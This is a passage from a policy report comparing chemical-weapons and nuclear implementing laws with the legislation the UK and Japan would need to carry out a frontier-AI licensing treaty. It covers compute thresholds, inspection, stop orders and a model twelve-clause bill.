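The resolution overlaps with the chemical convention. OPCW (2026) reaffirmed that full implementation of the convention is "in itself a contribution" to global anti-terrorism efforts. The Security Council can't pass a country's criminal law for it. A committee collects reports from governments and tries to match governments that need help with those that can offer it. Nearly every state has reported at least once, but the committee's 2022 review still found gaps, and the Council extended the committee's mandate to 2032.

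The United States or China could veto a similar resolution on AI. If neither did, the resolution could bind host states that preferred to stay outside a treaty. In 2004, some governments objected that the Security Council's fifteen members were legislating for everyone else. They would object more strongly to a resolution on a commercial technology in which two of the permanent members lead the world.

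### Britain's Chemical Weapons Act

The United Kingdom signed the Chemical Weapons Convention on 13 January 1993, the day it opened for signature, but took more than three years to pass a law implementing it. The government promised in November 1993 to work for the convention's effective implementation, but no bill followed. The Department of Trade and Industry published a discussion document in January 1995 and a draft bill that July. The bill grew from 27 clauses to 38 after industry and experts commented.

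When the Commons debated the bill on 23 November 1995, Labour's Adam Ingram and the Conservative Michael Jopling both blamed the department for the delay, according to Hansard (1995), the official record of Parliament. Ingram had heard that the minister previously in charge disliked regulating industry, even to control weapons. Both main parties supported the bill, as did the chemical industry, partly for commercial reasons. The convention would take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, and 42 states had already ratified. The Chemical Industries Association warned that British exporters would suffer if the UK was not among the first 65.

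Parliament then took a little over four months to pass the bill, which became law on 3 April 1996, according to Hansard's *Chemical Weapons Act*. The government ratified the convention on 13 May, according to a later UK Parliament committee report, and the Act came into force on 16 September. By December ministers had made regulations and set up an appeals procedure, and companies needed a licence for the most toxic chemicals, according to Hansard (1996). All this was in place before the convention took effect on 29 April 1997.

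The *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* covers nearly everything on the checklist of powers. It makes using, developing or possessing a chemical weapon a crime punishable by life imprisonment, and the offence also applies to acts by British nationals and companies abroad. Ministers can license the most dangerous chemicals, demand information, and have a suspicious object removed or a weapons plant destroyed. International inspectors have a right of entry, and obstructing them is an offence. The Act protects confidential information that companies hand over, and it lets ministers amend the Act if the convention changes.

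Britain's licensing rules under the Chemical Weapons Convention caused an argument that could recur with AI. The convention allows each country no more than one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals in total, so the minister said he saw no alternative to licensing everyone who held any. The Royal Society of Chemistry objected that researchers who used tiny amounts would need permission too. An AI treaty that capped a country's total computing power would create the same conflict with universities, because every small user would count towards the national limit. A treaty that covered only training runs above a set size would exempt most of them.

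Ingram pointed out that the words "national authority" did not appear in the bill. The department took on the role with seven staff. Ingram would have preferred a stand-alone agency, because the department also promoted exports and might not check a profitable order carefully. The minister replied that the work involved national security and that a department answerable to Parliament was the best safeguard. The arrangement has lasted, and the UK Government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025* recorded that the country had sent all its declarations to the OPCW on time.

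Britain also had to extend its chemical weapons law to places that Westminster does not ordinarily legislate for. It did so for Jersey through the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996 (Jersey) Order 1998* and for the overseas territories through the *Chemical Weapons (Overseas Territories) Order 2005*. Several of these places rely on company registration for income. An AI statute that left them out would let a developer easily move its legal home there while its staff stayed in London.

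### The UAE's nuclear law

The United Arab Emirates set up its nuclear regulator while it was negotiating for nuclear technology. In early 2008 it had no nuclear material under international safeguards. That April it published a policy renouncing uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel, the two processes that can yield material for a bomb. It also signed a non-binding memorandum with the United States that month.

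American law requires a formal agreement before companies can export significant nuclear technology. The United States and the UAE signed one in January 2009 and, after President Obama took office, a revised one on 21 May. The revised text made the UAE's promise on enrichment and reprocessing a legal obligation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*. If the UAE broke it, the United States could end cooperation and demand its equipment back.

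The UAE drafted a law at the same time and took advice on it from the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and France. The law is dated 10 September 2009. MEED's *Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed issues nuclear decree* (2009) reported that the state news agency announced it on 4 October, along with the board of a new Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation. Congress's review period for the agreement ended on 17 October, and the agreement took effect on 17 December. The authority's first director general was William Travers, an American who had been a senior official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

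The UAE Government's *Federal Decretal Law No. (6) of 2009* gave the authority the staff, laboratories and equipment of an existing office that regulated radioactive sources, but the authority's powers over nuclear plants were new. Article 2 bans enrichment and reprocessing plants, and Article 23 forbids any other controlled activity without a licence. Under later articles, the authority can inspect without warning, suspend a licence and demand information from operators, even if it is confidential. Licensees who hold nuclear material must keep accounts of it, and the authority must check that the country is meeting its treaty obligations.

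Article 3 applies the law in the free zones, the business districts where the UAE relaxes many of its rules to attract foreign companies. Without that article, companies could have argued that a free zone was exempt. The law has no equivalent of the British provision on nationals abroad. Its penalties are also modest for AI companies. Anyone who runs a nuclear facility without a licence faces up to a year in prison and a fine of one to ten million dirhams, or about $270,000 to $2.7 million. Fines for some other breaches can reach 50 million dirhams.

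The UAE did less well with another law from the same period. In August 2007, after American pressure over sensitive goods reaching Iran, it adopted a stronger export-control law. By July 2010 the government had still not issued regulations under it or fully staffed the office meant to oversee it, although customs and police were stopping some shipments. The Congressional Research Service briefing does not explain why the UAE carried out one law better than the other, but the incentives were different. The United States could not license nuclear exports under the agreement until the UAE brought into force a protocol giving international inspectors wider access, which it did in December 2010. Some members of Congress also wanted to make nuclear trade depend on better export controls, but the agreement took effect without that condition.

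### What carries over to AI

The basic design of the British and Emirati laws would suit AI because it does not depend on what is being regulated. Both laws forbid an activity or allow it only under licence, require those who carry it out to report, give inspectors access, and punish violations. The OPCW's two sets of criteria are also worth copying. The OPCW expects every party to have a minimum law, and those with relevant industry to add licensing and inspection rules. An AI treaty could require little of a country with no large data centres, as long as the country's duties grew when somebody decided to build one.

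Trade could serve as an incentive for AI regulation too. A supplier could withhold advanced chips from a Gulf state until it had a working regulator, much as the United States held back nuclear exports from the UAE. The pressure would weaken if another country offered comparable chips without conditions, and it could weaken if the supplier gave neighbouring states easier terms. The UAE foresaw unequal treatment in 2009 and obtained the right to seek changes if the United States gave another Middle Eastern state easier nuclear terms.

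The chemical convention's catch-all definition is harder to adapt for an AI law. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless somebody holds it for a permitted purpose and in a suitable quantity. In the 1995 debate, Ingram told the Commons about Russian scientists who had disclosed new nerve agents, one of them made from ingredients not on the convention's lists. The parties did not list agents of this family until 2019, but using them as weapons was illegal all along. A frontier model can't be classified by purpose in this way, because companies train it for lawful purposes and the same model can do both useful and dangerous things. An AI law would therefore depend more on its threshold, and a state that updated it five years late might be regulating the wrong models.

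Companies would probably also resist more. British chemical manufacturers did not want to make nerve gas, so the convention required only paperwork and some inspections from them. The department first estimated the cost at up to £8 million for the whole industry, and officials expected to reduce it by simplifying the forms. An AI treaty could restrict the main product of the companies it covered, which would give them much more reason than the chemical industry had in 1995 to fight a bill or ask ministers to delay it.

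Expertise in regulating AI would also be scarcer. The UAE could hire a director from a country that had regulated reactors for decades and ask five governments to comment on its draft. No country has licensed frontier training runs long enough to produce many people with comparable experience.

The greatest difference between these cases and an AI treaty is the time available. Britain took 39 months after signing the convention to pass its statute, which was soon enough because the convention took effect a year later. The UAE's regulator had more than ten years to hire and train staff before the country's first reactor started up in 2020. MIRI's draft treaty allows only 120 days for registering chips, and a developer could finish several training runs in the time Britain took to produce a draft bill.

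## What law would the United Kingdom need?

In 2024 the British government promised a law on frontier AI, but it has not introduced one. The only government bill before Parliament that touches on frontier AI is about cyber security. But Britain has some older powers over exports, company takeovers and emergencies that would help it carry out a treaty.

### The promised bill

Before the general election of July 2024, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won, the King's Speech, which sets out plans for new laws, committed the government only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". None of the bills announced that day dealt with frontier AI.

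In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he would legislate the following year to make AI companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. But in February 2025 newspapers reported that ministers were delaying the bill, partly to align with the new Trump administration. By June Kyle wanted a wider bill that would also cover copyright, to be introduced in the next session of Parliament. The safety rules then had to wait for a settlement between AI companies and the writers, musicians and publishers whose work the companies train on.

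The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill. It did carry the cyber-security bill over into the new session (Osborne Clarke, *Cyber security*, 2026). Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that summer, told his party conference in the autumn that he would use the G20 presidency to develop a "new global code" for AI (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). At the same conference Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence.

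### Does copyright law already ban frontier training?

Narayan's reasons for this claim were that Britain lacks the electricity and data centres to build superintelligence and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that the minister was overstating the position. A developer may train on its own material or on material it has licensed, so the obstacle is the cost and difficulty of getting licences. Owners can sue a developer that trains on their work without a licence, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime. The law also lets people doing non-commercial research copy works they can lawfully read, so that they can analyse them by computer.

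Copyright would be a poor way to carry out a treaty even if Narayan were right. Enforcement depends on owners choosing to sue, and they may prefer to sell a licence. Copyright also treats a small model and a dangerous one alike, and it does not stop a company from training abroad. The photo agency Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London over the training of an image generator. By the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain and dropped that part of the claim.

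Whether Britain has enough computing power to break a treaty depends on what the treaty forbids. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. If each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, the machine would take just over five days to pass 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban in MIRI's draft treaty begins. It would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 53 days and 10²⁶ in almost a year and a half. A British university could therefore already break the strictest of the proposed treaties, though Narayan may be right that nobody could build superintelligence in Britain today. The government is trying to attract more data centres by offering them faster planning decisions and grid connections in special zones.

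### How AISI gets access

Ministers set up AISI in November 2023 without an act of Parliament. Its access to models depends on developers' promises. At the Bletchley Park summit that month, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. Britain later signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but a court could not enforce them.

These promises let AISI test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, which it did with its American counterpart in late 2024. In 2026, however, the talks to keep this access ran from a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York, according to Narayan. The American government took part, which suggests that British access depends partly on its goodwill, although private companies own the models.

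AISI cannot make a developer hand over a model or explain how it trained one. If it finds a serious fault in testing, it cannot require a repair, more time for testing or a later release date. A developer may also use a new model internally for months before release, and AISI will learn about that only if the developer tells it. AISI staff who tried to access an unreleased model without permission could be committing an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. In October, Narayan urged the companies not to release systems they could not adequately control, according to the Cabinet Office, but he had no general power to forbid such releases.

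As a treaty party, the United Kingdom would need to give AISI a legal right of access to covered models, because the other parties would rely on British tests of every such model, including those whose developers did not want to cooperate. The current voluntary arrangement has advantages. Engineers may speak more openly to a partner than to a regulator who could fine their employer, and AISI can change its tests quickly because no statute prescribes them. AISI could therefore go on asking for access and use the legal right only when a company refused.

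### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025. It updates regulations from 2018 that require operators of essential services, such as power and water companies, to protect their computer systems. The bill adds large data centres and companies that manage IT for others. It applies to businesses that provide these services in the UK, wherever they are established, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. Regulators can inspect the businesses they cover and demand information from them. Under the bill as introduced, the maximum fine for a serious breach is £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company the size of Alphabet, 4% is about $16 billion.

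The original text did not treat AI as a separate risk. In February 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer tried to change that by proposing that reports of cyber incidents should take account of new kinds of failure in autonomous or adaptive systems, including failures caught in time. The minister declined the proposal (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026).

The Labour MP Alex Sobel then proposed a power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency. The clause is set out in Sobel (2026), in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, and MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru supported it. A minister could use the power only on reasonable grounds to believe that three conditions were met:

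- something had compromised an important computer system
- an AI system "used or deployed" by a data centre had caused or contributed to this
- the result was a catastrophic risk, such as severe, large-scale harm to human life

The clause would count an AI system as "used or deployed" only once it was available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. The minister therefore could not use the clause to stop a training run, or to switch off a dangerous model used only by its developer's staff. Sobel wrote the clause for accidents involving AI products, but a treaty would also need a power to prevent the development of some models.

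The Commons finished with the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* on 16 June (UK Parliament, 2025), and in September peers were still calling for an AI "kill switch". Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, reported the objection that British firms would also have to depend less on foreign technology. This is sensible, because a British minister could switch off a model in a British data centre but not one that British customers use on American servers.

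Other amendments would have required regulated AI services to prove that they could neither carry out nor support attacks on critical infrastructure, according to MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026). No developer could prove this about a general-purpose model, because a model that helps engineers find weaknesses in their own software can also help attackers find them. The same set of amendments included a government plan to let ministers order essential services to stop using technology from companies that threaten national security. Ministers could use this power to remove a model from hospitals and power stations, but its developer could still train new models.

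The government rejected the peers' AI amendments in September. This shows what ministers thought but not how the whole House of Lords would have voted, because the Lords were examining the bill in Grand Committee, where there are no votes and a single objection defeats an amendment.

A month later ministers changed their position. On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that he was considering how the bill could help people identify and report near misses, which Spencer had asked for in February. A week later the government tabled its own amendment on AI. Telecompaper said its purpose was to find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. Smith could also be right that it is a sweeping power over AI companies, because officials can't understand how a model caused an incident without examining the model. The extent of the power would depend on the regulations that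 ministers make under it.

On Smith's reading, the amendment could also cover the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, if an energy company built a product on it. That would be hard to enforce because the developer may have no contract with the energy company and no office in Britain, and may not know that anyone there is using its model.

The bill, including the amendment, was not yet law at the start of December 2026. Both Houses must agree on the same text before the bill can receive royal assent, and the Lords were still due to consider the Commons' latest changes on 7 December, as Business Quarter reported. Ministers would then have to consult industry and make regulations before the AI powers had any effect. Even before the amendment, the timetable for implementing the bill ran into 2029, according to Pinsent Masons.

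In the October package, the government wants to limit the sharing of information abroad to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A treaty body would probably have staff from China and many other countries, so Britain could not send it what regulators had learned under the bill unless Parliament made an exception. The restriction may still be wise for reports about weaknesses in British power stations.

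### Sobel's superintelligence ban

On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced a separate Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent AI systems. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Burnham to support the bill and to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

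Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbench MP to make a short speech in favour of a new law. Bills introduced under this rule almost never pass without the government's help, and this one had not become law by the start of December. The bill shows that a ban has supporters in several parties, which would matter if ministers signed a treaty that required one.

A ban on superintelligence would be hard to enforce as treaty legislation, because prosecutors would struggle to prove that an unfinished model was going to be superintelligent. An offence that covered only finished systems would come too late to prevent what the ban's supporters fear. This difficulty led MIRI's drafters to regulate compute instead of capability. Ministers could solve it by combining the ban with a compute threshold, so that prosecutors only had to prove the size of the training run.

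### Older powers that would help

The government was asked in February 2026 what law already applied to AI, and it listed data protection, competition, equality and online safety law, according to UK Parliament. Those laws do little to help a treaty party, and four other statutes are more useful.

The Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers control the transfer of technology out of the country, including by electronic means. They may normally do so only for certain purposes, which include preventing harm to national security and carrying out an international obligation. If a treaty required Britain to control the export of chips or half-trained models, ministers could do it by order, without a new act. This would help in the case of the late declaration, where the company copied its checkpoint to a foreign data centre. But the Act stops ministers from restricting scientific communication or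 the publication of information unless the restriction is necessary, so they would need strong reasons to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or unwind a deal that gives someone control over a sensitive company or asset. It covers ideas as well as property. In July 2022, ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a Chinese company, and they could probably block the sale of a model in the same way. But the Act applies only when someone acquires something, so a company that trains a dangerous model itself needs no approval under it. The Act also came too late to cover Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014.

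Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare and existing law is not enough, ministers can make emergency regulations that forbid almost any activity or confiscate property. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, they lapse after 30 days unless ministers renew them, and breaking them carries at most three months in prison. No government has used these powers, even during the covid pandemic. Ministers might be able to use them to shut down a model that was already causing serious harm, but a judge would probably not accept that a company's failure to get a licence was an emergency by itself.

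The United Nations Act 1946 lets the government carry out some binding Security Council decisions by order. If the Council ever adopted a resolution on AI like Resolution 1540, ministers could begin by making an order under the Act. They would have to keep closely to the resolution's terms, because in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down orders on terrorist finance that went further than the Act allowed.

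### Current law and the seven powers

Britain has none of the seven powers in full. The table compares the law in force with what the cyber bill would add.

| Power | Law in force | With the cyber bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban and punish | None | None |
| 2. License | Only for controlled exports | No change |
| 3. Require declarations | Only for some takeovers of AI companies | Large data centres and some incidents, but not training runs |
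| 4. Inspect | Only for other purposes, such as data protection | Security of large data centres; perhaps AI developers that supply essential services; no foreign inspectors |
| 5. Order a stop | Only in emergencies or to block a deal | Orders to essential services to stop using a supplier's technology |
| 6. Reach abroad | Export controls | Foreign companies that provide covered services in Britain |
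| 7. National authority | AISI has the expertise but no legal powers | More power to share information, but only with certain countries |

In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety and security. It found that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, which explains the top two rows of the table. No British official has the job of deciding whether a company may train a particular model, so there is no existing power for a new law to extend.

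The cyber bill would help most with a light treaty. If ministers used the October amendment broadly, they could already test some models and learn about some incidents. They would still need to cover developers whose models no essential service uses.

The bill's definition of a data centre would be too narrow for a strict treaty. As introduced, the bill covers data centres with a rated IT load of one megawatt or more, or ten megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own use. MIRI's draft requires registration above 16 H100 chips, which use about 20 kilowatts with their servers. One megawatt would power nearly 800 such chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about five weeks. A developer with its own site just under ten megawatts could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time without coming under the bill.

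### The shortest bill that would work

Parliament could pass a single clause letting ministers carry out the treaty by regulation, much as it did for European law in 1972. But the 1972 act did not allow ministers to create crimes punishable by more than two years in prison, and the Lords would probably resist giving them wider powers over an entire industry. Smith has already criticised the October amendment for arriving too late for proper debate. It would be safer to put the offences, the right of entry and the appeals in the new act and leave technical details to regulations.

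Britain could then meet the terms of a licensing treaty by passing a bill of twelve clauses. The outline below borrows from the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which has 39 sections, and from the amendments to the cyber bill.

1. *Thresholds.* Ministers set the size of a "controlled training run" by regulation and must keep to the treaty's figure. Separate runs that build the same model count together, so that a company cannot divide a run of 10²⁵ FLOP into ten smaller ones. In urgent cases a new threshold applies at once and lapses after 28 days unless Parliament approves it. Britain already makes many of its sanctions this way, and the delay would fit within the 30 days that MIRI's draft allows for emergency changes.

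2. *Offence.* It is a crime to carry out a controlled run without a licence, or knowingly to supply the computing power for one. Individuals can go to prison, and directors are liable if they agreed to the run. The authority can also fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, the same share as under the Online Safety Act 2023. A fixed sum would soon look like an ordinary business cost.

3. *Licences.* The national authority can grant a licence, attach conditions, and suspend or withdraw it. It must decide within a fixed time, and a company can appeal to a tribunal. Ministers can set an upper limit beyond which nobody may receive a licence, which would let the same act serve a treaty that bans large runs.

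4. *Declarations.* A developer must declare a controlled run before it starts, and again before it makes the run bigger. Owners of chips above a set capacity must register them and report when they move. The clause sets that capacity in chips or operations, since the cyber bill's megawatts would miss too much.

5. *Inspection.* Inspectors can enter any place where they reasonably suspect a controlled run, or where registered chips stand. If the occupier refuses, they need a warrant. International inspectors can come with them. They may not remove customers' data, and obstructing them is an offence. The bill does not need a clause on the inspectors' legal immunity, because the International Organisations Act 1968 already allows ministers to grant it by order.

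6. *Testing.* AISI can require access to a model above the threshold before its developer releases it or puts it to wide use inside the company. The developer must provide enough access, and enough information about the safeguards, for the tests to mean something.

7. *Incidents.* Developers must report serious incidents and near misses. The cyber bill's timetable would do, with a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. Employees who report a breach have legal protection.

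8. *Stop orders.* The authority can order a developer, a data-centre operator or both to halt a run or switch off a model. It can do so on reasonable suspicion of an unlicensed run or a broken condition, without having to prove an emergency. Sobel's shutdown clause supplies most of the safeguards: written reasons, and a High Court that can cancel the order or award compensation. It would also make data centres hold regular exercises, so that staff knew how to carry out an order safely.

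9. *Conduct abroad.* The offence applies to British nationals and companies anywhere, and to anyone in Britain who directs a run on foreign chips. A licence from another party to the treaty counts as a British one.

10. *The national authority.* A minister acts as the authority and can delegate the work. AISI does the testing, and a separate team of officials decides on licences.

11. *Information.* The authority can share confidential information with the treaty body and other parties, whatever limits the cyber bill sets. Anyone who leaks it commits an offence.

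12. *Commencement and extent.* The act takes effect when the treaty binds Britain, and ministers can suspend the licensing rules if Britain leaves. They can also extend the act to Jersey, the other Crown dependencies and the overseas territories by order.

Clause 9 would probably be the most disputed because of Google DeepMind. Its researchers in London could be working on a model that Google trains in the United States. The American licence would cover them if the United States had joined the treaty. Otherwise, they would need a British licence for a training run in the United States, and Alphabet might prefer to move them to California. Exempting them would be easier for the company, but Britain's licensing law would then not cover some of the most advanced AI work in the country.

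The choice of authority is also open to dispute. Naming a minister is quickest, and it has worked for chemical weapons. But the AI minister also has to attract investment from the companies he would license, much as the trade department in 1995 promoted the exports it was supposed to check. An independent regulator would be better protected from that pressure, but creating one would require several more clauses, and staffing it would take more time. AISI could become the regulator, though its testers might then lose some of the informal cooperation they depend on. Separating testing from regulation, as clause 10 does, keeps most of that cooperation.

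For a light treaty, ministers could drop clauses 2, 3, 5 and 8 but keep a penalty for failing to test or report. The remaining bill would be close to what Kyle planned in 2024. A treaty like MIRI's would need much more legislation. Its limits on research and publication would interfere with the right to free expression under the Human Rights Act 1998, and ministers would be wise to put them in a separate bill so that a dispute over them did not delay the licensing rules.

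When the cyber bill returns to the Lords, it will have been in Parliament for almost thirteen months, about three times as long as the chemical weapons bill took.

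## What law would Japan need?

Britain has promised a frontier AI law but has not passed one. Japan passed an AI law without penalties in May 2025, and its government began work on adding some in November 2026.

### A law to promote AI

Japan's AI Promotion Act is a basic law, a type of statute that sets out principles for a policy field and instructs the government to make plans. Parliament usually puts the binding detail in other statutes. Most of the Act's 28 articles concern what national and local government should do to encourage AI.

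Article 7 is in substance the only article that tells companies how to behave, according to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a law firm's guide to Japanese AI law. Under the official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025), businesses are to "endeavor" to use AI actively and "must cooperate" with government measures. That duty to cooperate is firmer than FPF's wording, "endeavor to cooperate", which is all the official text asks of research institutes and ordinary citizens. But the measures are those that promote AI, and a company could argue that an instruction to stop training a model isn't one of them.

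Article 16 requires the government to collect information about AI, analyse cases in which misuse has infringed people's rights, and give guidance and advice based on what it finds. It does not require companies to answer questions. Alongside the Act, the Diet passed resolutions asking officials not to burden companies or demand too much disclosure when they investigate.

The Act covers a wide range of businesses, including those that only use a chatbot at work. It has no express rule on companies abroad, but One Asia Lawyers note that the minister in charge told the Diet in April 2025 that it would apply to foreign businesses that serve Japanese customers.

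### The headquarters, the plans and the institute

The Act created an AI Strategy Headquarters, with the prime minister as its head and every other cabinet minister as a member. The headquarters can request documents and explanations from public bodies. It may also ask a private company for help when it finds this "particularly necessary", but the company can decline.

The headquarters also drafts the AI Basic Plan. The cabinet approved the first plan on 23 December 2025, aiming to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. It approved a second plan on 14 July 2026 and intends to revise the plan every year for now. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that the second plan's warning about AI-assisted cyberattacks was written with advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. The second plan commits the government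 to use Article 16 more quickly and to keep the AI Promotion Act under review.

The government issued guidelines under Article 13 of the Act four days before it approved the first plan. The guidelines list ten considerations, such as safety and transparency, and recommend that companies manage risks throughout a system's life, but nobody has to follow them. When the health ministry sent them to a hospital association in March 2026, its notice, 厚生労働省's *「人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の適正性確保に関する指針」の周知について（依頼）* (2026), described their purpose as encouraging voluntary action.

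Japan's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models, opened in February 2024 inside an agency that the economy ministry oversees. It had only a few dozen staff in late 2025, when the government planned to double that number and eventually match the size of its British counterpart. *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026), a set of slides from Japan's Cabinet Office, lists strengthening the institute as one of six themes in the spring 2026 review of the Basic Plan. Like the British institute, the Japanese one has no legal right to see a model.

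The government also wants Japan to have its own large models. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported that it planned to spend about one trillion yen over five years to support a new company, backed by SoftBank and others, that would build a trillion-parameter model. Training such a model on 15 trillion tokens could take 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under a licensing treaty with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, Japan would have to decide whether to license a project it was funding. But many large models use only some of their parameters at a time, and if a tenth were active, the training run would fall just below the threshold.

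### Does administrative guidance work?

Administrative guidance is a request or advice from officials that a company may lawfully refuse. Japanese ministries have governed industry this way for decades. Guidance is quick to issue and easy to revise, which suits a technology that changes every few months. FPF traces the Act to a belief in "agile governance", the idea that rigid rules written in advance soon become obsolete. Companies have reasons to comply, since they deal with the same ministry for years and may need its goodwill later. In spring 2020, during the covid pandemic, most businesses that the government asked to close did so, even though it could not fine those that stayed open.

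Guidance has often worked because officials had some other power over the company. In 1965 the trade ministry asked steelmakers to cut production, and Sumitomo Metal refused. The ministry threatened to reduce the company's quota of imported coking coal, and Sumitomo gave way. Officials are less free to do this today because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 forbids them to treat a company badly for declining guidance. AI developers also don't need an import quota or operating licence that a ministry could withhold.

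Publishing names can fail too. Osaka named pachinko parlours that had ignored its request to close in April 2020, and some of them then drew more customers. The Diet added fines to the pandemic law in February 2021.

On 18 November 2026, a working group under the Cabinet Office reported that some companies had refused to cooperate with surveys under Article 16, according to *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), an article from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The group did not identify the companies or the surveys, so we can't tell whether the companies were foreign or whether the refusals concerned frontier models. But if companies refuse to answer questions, officials are unlikely to persuade them all to abandon a training run.

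Foreign developers have fewer of the long relationships that make guidance effective. Some have offices in Tokyo and many Japanese customers, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the government. But the people who decide what to train are elsewhere, and the company may earn little of its revenue in Japan. When Japan wanted Apple and Google to open their smartphone systems to competitors, it passed a law in 2024 rather than relying on guidance. A company that breaks certain rules in that law can owe 20% of its relevant Japanese sales.

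Guidance could not meet a treaty duty to punish violations, even if every company obeyed it. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every party to have criminal laws against violations, however law-abiding its chemical companies are. Other governments would also find it hard to check a system of requests, many of them oral. Guidance would still be a useful first step, because the authority avoids weeks of procedure when a developer corrects a fault on request.

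### The 2026 plan for binding rules

*責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (殿村, 岡田 and colleagues, 2024) shows that advisers to the ruling party were already asking in February 2024 whether frontier models needed a law. A year later the government's expert panel preferred a mixture of existing laws and guidelines, and the AI Promotion Act followed. When the Diet passed the Act, it asked the government to consider regulation if new risks appeared that existing law could not handle.

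The working group first met on 28 October 2026. Three of its seven members had helped write the 2024 paper. Members said that Article 16 worked in some respects but not others, and that no law covered the stage when companies develop and test models, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). They also worried that if Japan could not enforce new rules abroad, the burden would fall mainly on Japanese companies.

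On 11 November the group heard from six companies. Anthropic's Japanese branch said voluntary efforts by developers were not enough. It supported binding rules for frontier developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months, and asked for a single evaluation to be accepted in several countries. Google wanted no duties before release and would limit incident reports to cases of serious harm in Japan. SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary, asked for rules that applied in the same way wherever a company or its servers were located.

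A government panel presented the outline of a bill to amend Japan's AI law on 27 November, according to a Jiji Press report carried in Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). The bill would require providers of advanced AI services to take safety measures and report serious incidents. The government could issue recommendations and orders, and punish companies that disobeyed the orders. The government intends to finish the bill soon and send it to the Diet.

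The working group's plan would in effect create a special category for frontier models, but nobody has yet set the threshold. The category would cover services whose AI is capable enough to play a central part in a serious cyberattack or in terrorism with chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons, or to cause grave disruption by behaving unexpectedly. In its papers, the group compared the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP with California's 10²⁶ but chose neither. One member pointed out that the compute needed for a given capability would fall, so officials would have to test capability as well.

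Developers would have to make their models refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and prevent the models from breaking into other companies' servers, according to IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Kyodo news agency report. If officials found the measures inadequate, they would first recommend improvements, then issue an order, and only then seek a penalty.

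The size of the penalties is unconfirmed. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal 2026) reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), on-site inspections and up to a year in prison. The Jiji and Kyodo accounts contain none of these details, and the working group's outline of 18 November set no penalties and did not mention inspections. A fine of 100 million yen would be about thirty times South Korea's maximum but small compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

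If the Diet passes a bill like this, Japan will have a frontier AI statute, because the duties will depend on what a model can do and the government will be able to enforce them. The statute would still be a poor fit for a treaty on AI development. The working group wrote that it would not be appropriate to regulate development or use in themselves, or to punish companies directly for how they develop AI. It proposed to cover services, including foreign ones, that have a certain amount of use in Japan. A company could therefore train a very capable model in Hokkaido for customers abroad without being covered. The statute would cover an American company with millions of Japanese users, but Japan could not observe that company's training runs.

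The three-step procedure would also be slow. In the example of the late declaration, the run finished on day 44. If officials could not issue an order until the company had rejected a recommendation, the model might be complete before the order arrived.

### What trade and economic security law can do

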